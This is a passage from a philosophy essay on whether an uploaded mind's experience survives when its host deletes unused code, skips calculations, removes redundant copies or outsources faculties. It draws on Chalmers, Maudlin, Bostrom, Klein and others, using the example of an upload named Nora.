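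Mallah finds two weaknesses in Chalmers's reply. First, if the deletions affect only the code for vision, the circuits that form beliefs remain intact, and the robot might go on believing that it sees bright red after it has stopped experiencing the colour. Second, an opponent of functionalism could use the same reply to argue that chips gradually destroy Dave's beliefs while preserving his behaviour. Chalmers can answer the second objection more easily than the first, because chips preserve the causes and effects that he thinks make a state a belief, while deletions remove some of them.

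### How could an unused part matter?

Chrisley (2006), in *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, argues that the computational view can let unused parts affect experience without conflicting with physicalism. Two machines that would respond differently to some input must already differ physically. Deleting a branch changes something physical, such as the charges in a memory chip. He adds that ordinary explanations often appeal to what would have happened. For example, we explain why a calculator shows 12 after somebody enters 7 + 5 by saying that it adds, which implies that it would have shown 13 for 7 + 6. He also says that if Bishop's argument were right, computational states could not explain anything.

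Chrisley also suggests how unused abilities might contribute to an experience. On one theory of perception, what we experience depends on what we expect to sense if we move. When Nora looks at an apple, it seems to her to have a back, and this might consist partly in her program's readiness to produce certain states if she walked round it. Deleting that readiness could make the apple look flat to her, even if she never moves. This explanation works well for seeing an apple, but it is less clear how movements nobody makes would contribute to the pain of a toothache. It also gives no reason to think that the strip of metal in Olympia's gears matters. The strip is a physical difference, but some physical differences, such as dust on the floor, presumably don't affect experience.

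Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, tries to keep the computational view without making unused parts matter. The problem, as he describes it, is that consciousness seems to depend on activity while computation depends on structure. He defines running a program by the dispositions of the material that carries it out. A disposition is a tendency to behave a certain way in certain conditions, such as salt's tendency to dissolve in water. On this account, a system can run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on all of them. If Turing's wheel lost its brake, it could still run the brake-off part of its program. Similarly, Nora's program could run her week of bookkeeping without the code for remembering the sea.

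The philosopher Gary Bartlett has argued that Klein's proposal fails to save computational theories of experience. One difficulty is deciding how many inputs a system must be able to handle. If handling only the inputs it actually gets is enough for a system to run Nora's program, we need some other way to rule out the mileage counter with convenient labels. Klein (2019) relates Maudlin's argument to arguments that computations can be found in any sufficiently complex object. If the system has to handle more inputs than it gets, some unused abilities matter again. Klein can say that only the active parts need the right dispositions, but we would still have to explain why an active neuron's responses to signals that never arrive matter when those of its idle neighbour don't.

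### A brain with pieces missing

Mallah accepts the computational view and answers Bishop differently. He imagines removing parts of a brain without replacing them and supplying the remaining parts with exactly the signals the missing ones would have sent. Experience can't stay the same as more of the brain is removed, because in the end there is no brain left. He also thinks experience wouldn't vanish suddenly, so it must become more and more partial.

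He illustrates this with a sum. An intact brain adds 23 and 45, gets 68, and notes that it didn't need to carry a one. Without the part that handled the units, the rest of the brain still adds 2 and 4, gets 6, and receives the usual signal that there is nothing to carry. It concludes that it has added two two-digit numbers, but it doesn't know that 3 plus 5 is 8. Mallah applies the same reasoning to Bishop's deletions. A component that only follows a fixed script contributes no more than a missing one, so the robots have less and less experience as the series goes on.

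This reply saves the computational view by giving up the fading argument. Mallah says that a brain without a visual system, but with its belief-forming parts intact, would be convinced that it was seeing. He concludes that a conscious system can be wrong about its own experience, which is what Chalmers finds implausible in Joe. But someone who shares Chalmers's view can dispute the example. Hardly anyone thinks that replacing the eyes with a perfect supply of signals to the optic nerve would end sight. Perhaps one could also supply the signals further in, and the person would still see as long as the parts that judge what they see remained. It would be surprising if those parts were enough for seeing all the detail of a basketball game, but Mallah gives no argument for his claim that they aren't.

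### Can a recording have a toothache?

Anyone who denies that unused abilities matter to consciousness has to explain why a recording of brain activity wouldn't be conscious. *How much can we change the causality of the brain and keep consciousness* (2022) discusses a thought experiment that begins with a 30-second recording of every voltage spike in a person's 86 billion neurons. Researchers can already make such recordings for small numbers of neurons. If each neuron fired about once a second, the full recording would contain about 2.6 trillion spikes.

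Maudlin describes a thought experiment in which Arnold Zuboff cuts every connection between a brain's neurons and scatters them across the universe. Each neuron has a cartridge attached that makes it fire whenever it would have fired if still connected. If an experience required only that each neuron fire at the right moment, the scattered neurons would still have it. Maudlin answers that the neurons no longer play any role in one another's activity, since each would fire whatever the others did. He thinks experience depends on active causal connections as well as on the pattern of firing.

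The table compares three views about what matters for Nora's toothache.

| What experience depends on | Unused code deleted | Machine that can follow only one course, each state causing the next | Recording played into disconnected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the parts would have done | May lose some or all of it | No toothache | No toothache |
| Causes at work during the run | Toothache unchanged | Same toothache | No toothache |
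| Only what each part does | Toothache unchanged | Same toothache | Same toothache |

Each view has consequences that are hard to accept. If it matters what the parts would have done, removing an idle part can end an experience, and so can rust that would have stopped that part from working. If only the activity matters, a recording can be in pain. The view that causes matter avoids both results, but implies that a machine that could never have done anything else may be in pain. It also still relies on counterfactuals, because when we say that one neuron made another fire, we usually mean that the second wouldn't have fired without the first. But this counterfactual concerns neurons that took part, which makes it easier to accept than pain that depends on jammed machinery that was never used.

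### Skipping a calculation or deleting it

A host can save a lot of work by skipping calculations that make no difference at the moment. Suppose one of Nora's neurons has a voltage of 8 above rest and loses a tenth of it at each step. If no signals arrive for 20 steps, the program can multiply once by 0.9²⁰, which is about 0.12, to get 0.97, instead of doing 20 multiplications. If a signal had arrived at the seventh step, the program would have calculated the voltage then. The host could also stop updating the circuits that store the memory of the seaside holiday, as long as the program brings them up to date whenever something needs them.

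Skipping leaves Nora able to do everything she could do before, but reduces the activity inside her program. Deleting idle code removes abilities without changing that activity. Deletion should therefore be more worrying than skipping to someone who thinks experience depends on what would have happened in other circumstances, and less worrying to someone who thinks it depends on what does happen.

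A careless host could exploit this disagreement. Suppose the holiday circuits have been running in the background. The host stops updating them, arguing that Nora can still use them. A month later it deletes them, arguing that they weren't doing anything. Each edit meets one standard, but together they remove both the activity and the ability. To avoid this, the host would have to judge both edits together by a single standard, comparing the final program with the program as it was before the first edit.

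Skipped code might also sit on a disk that fails without anyone noticing. If the week ends before the program tries to read the disk, the failure, like the rust on Olympia's chains, removes only an ability that wasn't used. On the view that unused abilities matter, something about Nora changed when the disk failed. If the disk held only one memory, the change is presumably tiny, since a woman who has forgotten a holiday can still have a toothache. The worry is serious if the disk held most of what she could have thought or said.

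A host could build a practical version of Olympia. Suppose a customer wants Nora's week of bookkeeping run again to check the accounts. The host has kept her outputs from the first run, along with a full copy of her program's state from the start of each minute. During the second run, the computer compares each input with the original and plays back the old output if they match. If an input differs, the computer loads the latest saved state, runs the program forward to the present step and lets it take over. This setup needs only one copy of the program, whereas Olympia needed thousands of copies of Klara. Apart from a possible delay when the program takes over, Nora's full input-output behaviour is unchanged, including what she would say if somebody mentioned the sea.

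But if all the inputs match, nothing calculates her neurons' voltages during the second week. This playback has neither the activity nor the causes that produced the toothache the first time. Chalmers can also deny that it has her brain's organization, since he requires separate parts that affect one another. Only someone who thinks the right behaviour is enough for pain could be confident that she felt the toothache both times.

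### Two copies of the same toothache

Backup copies raise a different question, because they are fully active. Suppose Nora's program runs on two computers in lockstep, so that one can take over if the other fails. Switching one off halves the computation and changes none of her outputs. In *Quantity of experience* (Bostrom, 2006), Nick Bostrom argues that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences rather than sharing one.

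Bostrom's main reason is moral. If identical brains shared one experience, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain. The universe may well be infinite, and if it is, chance would produce every possible state of a human brain somewhere. Every possible pain would then already exist, so nobody could cause new pain. He also finds it odd that, on this view, a person's brain might stop producing experience at 10:34 tonight because it had entered a series of states that some distant brain had already been through.

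He also gives a reason from science. In an infinite universe, some observers mistakenly measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang as 3.1 kelvin, when it is really 2.7. We can trust our reading of 2.7 because far more observers get the right answer than the wrong one. But if identical experiences counted only once, however many brains had them, the wrong reading might be just as common an experience as the right one.

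Bostrom then asks when a second experience would appear if one computer gradually became two. He assumes that a suitable program has experiences, and in his example the computer simulates both a mind and its surroundings. He describes the four steps of the process for a single copper wire.

1. Current flows along the wire.
2. Somebody imagines a plane that divides the wire lengthwise. No current crosses it.
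3. A thin sheet of insulation goes in where the plane was.
4. The two halves move far apart.

Splitting every other component the same way produces two complete computers. Imagining a plane can't create an experience, and moving apart halves that already work independently shouldn't either, so the second experience must appear when the insulation is added. No current was crossing the plane before then, but some would have crossed if something had blocked the upper half of the wire. The insulation prevents this, and Bostrom concludes that something like counterfactual dependence is crucial to how many minds there are. He notes that a dispositional account, like Klein's, gives the same result.

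Bostrom's insulation is awkwardly similar to the metal in Olympia's gears. Neither changes what happens during the run, but the insulation adds a stream of experience while the metal removes one. Maudlin would presumably find both results hard to believe. Someone who thinks there is obviously one experience before the splitting begins and two when the computers are in different cities therefore has a reason to take unused possibilities seriously.

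### Less pain that feels the same

Bostrom also considers splitting the computer only partway, by insulating one component at a time. If every logic gate becomes two parallel gates whose outputs immediately rejoin, there is no second experience, because a single gate is far too simple to have one. As the separated sections get larger, one may eventually be large enough to have had some experience on its own, in which case that fragment of experience exists twice.

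Alternatively, the insulation might run through the whole computer but be so thin that signals sometimes leak across. Bostrom approaches this case by considering a single computer with unreliable parts. He imagines a gate that follows its rule 95 per cent of the time and otherwise outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, so that its output is right 97.5 per cent of the time. If a calculation uses this gate 100 times, the chance that every output is right is 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 8 per cent, but the chance that the gate follows its rule every time is only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. So in roughly 93 per cent of the runs where every output is right, at least one was right by luck. Bostrom suggests that the computer really carries out the program in runs without malfunctions and only mimics it in the lucky ones.

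He then considers gates that have no reliable mechanism inside and are simply disposed to give the right output with a probability of 0.99. A run of 1,000 operations would be free of errors about once in 23,000 attempts. A series of computers, each slightly less reliable than the last, could all happen to complete the same run perfectly. The most reliable one has the experience, and a computer whose outputs are pure chance does not. Bostrom finds it implausible that the experience disappears at some exact level of reliability. It can't disappear part by part either, because every part depends on equally unreliable gates. He therefore proposes that the *quantity* of experience falls while its quality stays the same. A computer might have 0.85 of a mind, although he gives no formula for calculating that number from its gates' reliability.

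Bostrom says that when a pain falls from 1 unit to 0.3, the pain doesn't feel any milder, but there is less of it, in the same sense as when one person has a pain that two people had before. On this view, ten computers that each had 0.3 units of Nora's toothache would together contain as much pain as three reliable ones. He also mentions that we could instead say it is indefinite whether an unreliable computer runs the program at all, and he treats fractions as a possible way to make our idea of a mind more precise.

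A host who removes redundancy can reduce the amount of experience without affecting anybody's reports. If Nora has a toothache on both of her computers, switching one off reduces the total from 2 units of experience to 1. The remaining Nora feels exactly what she felt before and describes it correctly. The reduction is good when she is in pain, but it would be bad if she were enjoying herself. On Bostrom's account, however, replacing forty of her neurons with one removes no experience if the forty always do the same thing and their signals soon rejoin, because the extra neurons couldn't have had any experience on their own. A duplicate of her whole visual system that ran separately for several minutes would be a harder case.

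Using cheaper, less reliable chips might also reduce the quantity of experience. Ordinary chips make so few errors that the reduction would presumably be tiny. But if a host let the error rate rise to save electricity, the reduction could be larger, and a run that happened to have no errors would show no sign of it.

Joe might have less of Dave's experience without having a paler one, and Bostrom thinks this possibility undermines the fading argument. Joe would then be right that the uniforms look bright, and nobody in the series would be mistaken. Mogensen objects that this leaves the end of the series unexplained. If a fall in quantity always preserves the quality of the experience, Robot has the same bright experience as Dave, only less of it, and so is conscious. If the quality stays the same until the last replacement ends the experience, then experience disappears suddenly, and Bostrom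 does not argue against Chalmers's reasons for ruling that out.

Bostrom has a possible answer. If a hundred people have the same toothache and recover one at a time, the last recovery takes the world from a severe pain to none, but it removes no more pain than any of the others. Similarly, if each replacement reduces Joe's quantity of experience by the same amount, the last is no more dramatic than the first. A bigger problem is that Bostrom's cases don't explain why Joe's quantity of experience should fall at all. He ties quantity to how reliable and how separate the parts are, and a good chip is at least as reliable as a neuron.

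The idea fits Bishop's robots better, because each deletion removes some of the counterfactual structure that Bostrom thinks matters. If each of the thousand deletions removed an equal share, the robot with 400 deletions would have 0.6 units of R1's experience. It would still see bright red, and it would be right to say so. Bostrom doesn't discuss these robots, and losing alternatives may not have the same effect as having unreliable parts. But if it does, pruning could reduce Nora's toothache to a tiny fraction of a unit without making it hurt any less, and she would be right throughout about how it felt.

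## Edits that change behaviour slightly, and faculties handed to outside services

When a host promises that an edit won't change Nora's behaviour, the promise might cover every input she could receive, only those she is likely to receive, or only those the host has tested. If it covers only likely inputs, an optimizer can remove much more than if it covers all possible inputs.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, put the strictest standard into symbols. Let *b*ₛ(*w*) be the output that a machine in state *s* would give after a sequence of inputs *w*. Two states *s* and *t* have the same behaviour only if

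*b*ₛ(*w*) = *b*ₜ(*w*) for every possible *w*

A trace player, their term for a machine that stores the outputs for one series of inputs and plays them back, fails this test as soon as an input differs. They think even the strict standard isn't enough for consciousness, because a lookup table could meet it.

One of their examples is a machine that stores two binary digits, *x* and *y*, and always outputs *x*. At each step, *y* moves into the place of *x*. The new *y* is 1 if exactly one of the old *x* and the input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The strict standard distinguishes all four of the machine's possible states, because the present output is *x* and the next is *y*. But if somebody is going to switch the machine off after the present output, *y* can no longer affect anything, and an optimizer that preserves only the remaining outputs can delete it.

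Slepnev makes a similar point about an upload with ten seconds left to live. In that time Nora could say perhaps 25 words, and probably nothing interesting about consciousness. A much simpler program could produce anything she might say, but the host would hardly be justified in removing her last ten seconds of experience.

He also imagines an upload who is never asked about a certain childhood experience, so the uploading machine can delete the memory as another unused part. His most troubling example is a thought that does affect behaviour, but only by a few bits, where one bit is enough to settle a choice between two options. Suppose that remembering her grandmother's kitchen leads Nora to order soup instead of salad. The optimizer could replace the memory with a passing thought about the weather that also leads her to order soup, leaving her behaviour at lunch unchanged.

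Somebody replied to Slepnev that no thought is that isolated, because a person can always be asked what they are thinking. If asked, the original Nora would have described the kitchen, and the edited Nora would have mentioned the weather. On this view, changing what she would have said makes her a very slightly different person with very slightly different experiences, even if nobody asks.

The reply is right about the strict standard, which the soup edit fails. It doesn't help customers whose host promises only to preserve likely behaviour. It also depends on people answering truthfully if asked. Slepnev points out that he would still be conscious if he were mute, or if his religion forbade him to talk about consciousness.

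### A thousand changes too small to notice

No host could test every possible input, so a host will test a sample and tolerate some differences. Suppose each edit alters 0.1 per cent of Nora's responses, and which responses it alters is independent of the earlier edits. A test of 500 randomly chosen questions would show no difference between one version and the next about 61 per cent of the time. Even a complete comparison would show a difference of only 0.1 per cent, so every edit would pass if the host allowed a difference of 1 per cent between neighbouring versions.

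After 1,000 edits, about 63 per cent of responses (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) have changed at least once. Some may have changed back, especially where a question has few possible answers. If every question had only two, about 43 per cent of the final answers would differ from the originals.

A host who applied the same 1 per cent limit to the difference from the *original* Nora would have to stop much sooner. Ten edits alter just under 1 per cent of her responses, and the eleventh takes the total over the limit.

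To compare Nora with the original, the host needs to keep an unedited copy and give it the same inputs. A record of what she used to say isn't enough, because she would have changed over a year of work even without the edits. Running the copy all the time would use more computation than the edits saved, but the host could run it on a sample of her days.

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, suggests a related safeguard for uploads who change themselves. An upload could appoint a copy of itself as an overseer, with authority to reverse the changes within some period if the copy thought they were for the worse. The overseer might notice a gradual change of character that no single comparison would reveal. It would also miss a loss of experience that left behaviour unchanged, unless it could examine the program and knew what to look for.

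The number of altered responses is also a crude measure of harm. An edit that replaces "large" with "big" in 63 per cent of Nora's answers gives little cause for concern, but one that alters only 1 per cent of her answers could remove every complaint she would ever make about pain.

### Falling asleep, and going back to the trilobites

Chalmers accepts that experience can fade gradually, as it does when someone falls asleep. He thinks it also fades as we go back along the evolutionary line from people to trilobites, which are extinct sea creatures. These cases don't trouble him, because functioning changes along with experience. For example, a trilobite can't tell twenty shades of red apart, as Joe can.

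Neither of Chalmers's arguments therefore rules out Nora's experience fading through edits that also alter her behaviour. Suppose each of 1,000 edits makes her toothache slightly weaker and her complaints slightly milder. She first calls it agony, then an ache, then a twinge, and finally says that her tooth is fine, and she is right at every stage. A similar series could dull everything she sees and hears. If her memories were intact, she would describe the decline accurately when asked to compare the present with the past. Chalmers's arguments don't establish how much functioning she could lose before her experience disappeared.

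We also can't assume that behaviour and experience decline at the same rate. Chalmers mentions that a person who falls asleep may start to dream, and then very likely has intense experiences. Yet the dreamer shows almost none of their usual behaviour. So a large change in behaviour needn't involve a large loss of experience, and the effect on experience presumably depends on which inner processes have changed.

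One could try to extend the fading argument to systems that are almost isomorphs. If an edit barely changed the processes by which Nora judges her toothache but removed most of the pain, she would be almost as wrong as Joe. Kanai and Ma think an exact match is too much to demand of realistic systems. They assume that a small change in organization changes experience at most proportionately. Anyone who accepts Chalmers's argument has good reason to find this assumption plausible.

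But the assumption is about organization, and an edit that changes only one response in a thousand may have replaced every neuron in the program. The assumption also does little to rule out a large loss over a long series of edits. If each edit could remove up to 0.1 per cent of the experience Nora started with, 1,000 edits could remove all of it.

### Uploads that hire out their own thinking

A host who wants larger savings can stop running some of Nora's faculties and buy the results from someone else. Bostrom imagines an economy that works this way. In his scenario, some people upload themselves and make many copies. Researchers then learn to isolate faculties, which he calls modules, and connect them to modules from other minds. Competition favours modules built to a common standard because they work together more easily.

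An upload who needs to do some accounts buys time from a company called Arithmetic-Modules Inc. Others hire a language module to put their thoughts into words, or an executive module to examine their goals and manage their property. Some uploads would rather do their own thinking. They get less done for the same money, so the others gradually outcompete them. They might die out, or survive while their share of the population and its wealth shrinks.

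The result could be what Bostrom calls an "uninhabited society", which is rich and full of structures more intricate than anything that exists today, but has nobody in it whose welfare matters. He compares these structures with multinational corporations, which can be very complex but which most people assume have no feelings beyond those of the people in them. He would regret the loss of conscious minds, though he has no objection to minds made of silicon.

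Bostrom describes this outcome to show that we have no good reason to trust evolution to lead somewhere desirable, not to predict it. He admits that the most efficient bundle of abilities might be about the size of a human mind. A mathematics module might have to fit a particular language module, and both might have to fit a particular executive module, so that mixing modules would rarely work. But he sees no compelling reason to count on this, since human minds may be the best design only within the limits of human brains.

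Bostrom's uploads also want improvement, whereas Nora's host promised to keep her the same. They hire a professional language module because it expresses their thoughts *better* than they could. In a comparison with the original, each improvement would count as a fault, and the customer would probably ask the host to ignore it. Bostrom considers taxing outsourcing and subsidizing minds that keep their faculties. He thinks a country that did this alone would fall behind its rivals, so the policy would need worldwide coordination.

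### Where Nora ends and her services begin

Suppose Nora's host replaces her ability to recognize faces with an outside service. We could apply the fading argument to what remains on her own server (the core), or to the core and the service together.

If the service ran exactly the neurons that the host had removed and returned their signals at the same program steps, the combined system would be an isomorph of the original Nora. The distance between the computers wouldn't matter, as in Chalmers's story of gradual uploading, where an outside computer can do the neurons' work. But this arrangement saves no computation. The savings come from a service that uses a different method to recognize faces with less computation and works for thousands of uploads at once. The combined system then matches the original only if we treat face recognition as a single part.

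That may be enough as long as the core still does all of Nora's judging and remembering, for the same reason as when a trained network replaced her visual system. It makes little difference here whether we count only the core as Nora or include the service too.

The choice matters when she hands over her words and decisions to outside services. Suppose the core sends a brief signal about her tooth, and a language module turns it into "I've been in agony since breakfast". The module has composed complaints for thousands of other customers, so her wording is poor evidence of how much she hurts. An executive module might book a dentist on receiving the same signal, before anything in the core has judged that the tooth hurts. If the core no longer forms beliefs about her pain, it can lose the pain without being wrong about it. The combined system might still contain such a belief, spread across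 several companies' computers, but we would need a further argument to show that the system was a single subject who could be wrong about its own experience.

Philosophers disagree about where a mind stops. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (Zhao, 2026) proposes that an outside system can become part of a person's thinking if it meets three conditions. The person and the system must adapt to each other over a sustained period (Zhao suggests at least six months). The system must do the job as the person would, including in new situations. And each must causally affect the other. A calculator shared by thousands of uploads would fail, because it doesn't adapt to Nora. A language module might pass if it had spent a year learning her turns of phrase while she came to depend on it.

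But Zhao claims only that cognitive functions can move into outside systems, not that consciousness can. Zhao expects felt experience to be among the hardest things to capture, because part of it may never show in behaviour. So a host couldn't use these conditions to argue that Nora's pain had moved to the service along with her way of describing it.

At the other extreme, Gertler's *The Narrow Mind* argues that the mind is narrower than most philosophers believe, including many who confine it to the brain or nervous system. On such a view, the services would hardly count as parts of Nora. Some of her original circuits might not have counted either, in which case outsourcing them would take nothing from her mind.

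There may also be no definite answer. *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* (Schwitzgebel and Nelson, 2023) describes a possible mind, based on one in a science fiction novel by Ann Leckie, that is a borderline case between a single mind and a group of individuals who communicate. Nora and her modules could be a similar case. If thousands of other uploads share her modules, the combined systems would also overlap, and each module would belong to thousands of systems that might each be a subject.

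### If consciousness earns its keep

One of Slepnev's critics doubts that any of this would happen, because they think consciousness does something useful and customers would notice its absence. The critic argues that living things are very efficient, so evolution probably wouldn't have produced consciousness unless it was needed. Producing a person's behaviour without it would be like driving to Los Angeles with every stop, start and turn set in advance and no feedback on the way.

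This is a good objection to a trace player, which couldn't respond to an unexpected red light. But a program can use feedback without having experiences. Cruise control measures a car's speed and corrects it, and presumably feels nothing. Slepnev replies that consciousness might play a large part in causing behaviour, and a smaller program might still produce the same behaviour without it. Proving that the shortest program in Hoel's argument exists doesn't establish whether it would be conscious.

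Slepnev's reply seems correct. Horses did useful work on farms for centuries, and then tractors did it more cheaply. The critic could still be right that nothing more efficient than consciousness can do all of a person's work, but the usefulness of consciousness in humans doesn't show that.

In Orbiter's *Will Robots Wake Up?*, the philosopher Susan Schneider gives a reason to expect a more efficient substitute for consciousness. People seem to need consciousness for unfamiliar tasks that take slow, deliberate attention, whereas an experienced driver can follow a familiar road without much of it. A system that had mastered everything might find nothing unfamiliar, so consciousness could become "outmoded". However, doing a task without thinking about it is different from having no experience, since a bookkeeper who adds up columns automatically can still feel a toothache.

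Even if unfamiliar tasks require consciousness, a business might not need much of it. A post on the blog Conscious Entities (2017) observes that people can work out a plan and then turn it into a procedure for simple computers to follow. A host could keep one conscious Nora to invent new bookkeeping methods and run 10,000 simple programs that apply them. The post also warns that we might miss out on the best algorithms if we refuse to make robots conscious. That gives a host a reason to keep some minds conscious, but not every copy.

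*Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, describes the worry that artificial minds may end up without consciousness if it isn't the most effective way for them to earn a living. Bostrom had already considered whether consciousness might survive as a signal of some other valuable quality, as a peacock's tail signals health. He doubts it, because an auditor could inspect an upload directly and certify the quality using fewer resources than the signal would require.

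Anyone who expects people to notice if consciousness disappeared also has to consider who would notice, and when. If Nora's work got slightly worse with each of 1,000 edits, a host who compared each version only with the previous one might never notice the decline. A customer might notice, but would probably accept somewhat worse bookkeeping at a 150th of the price.
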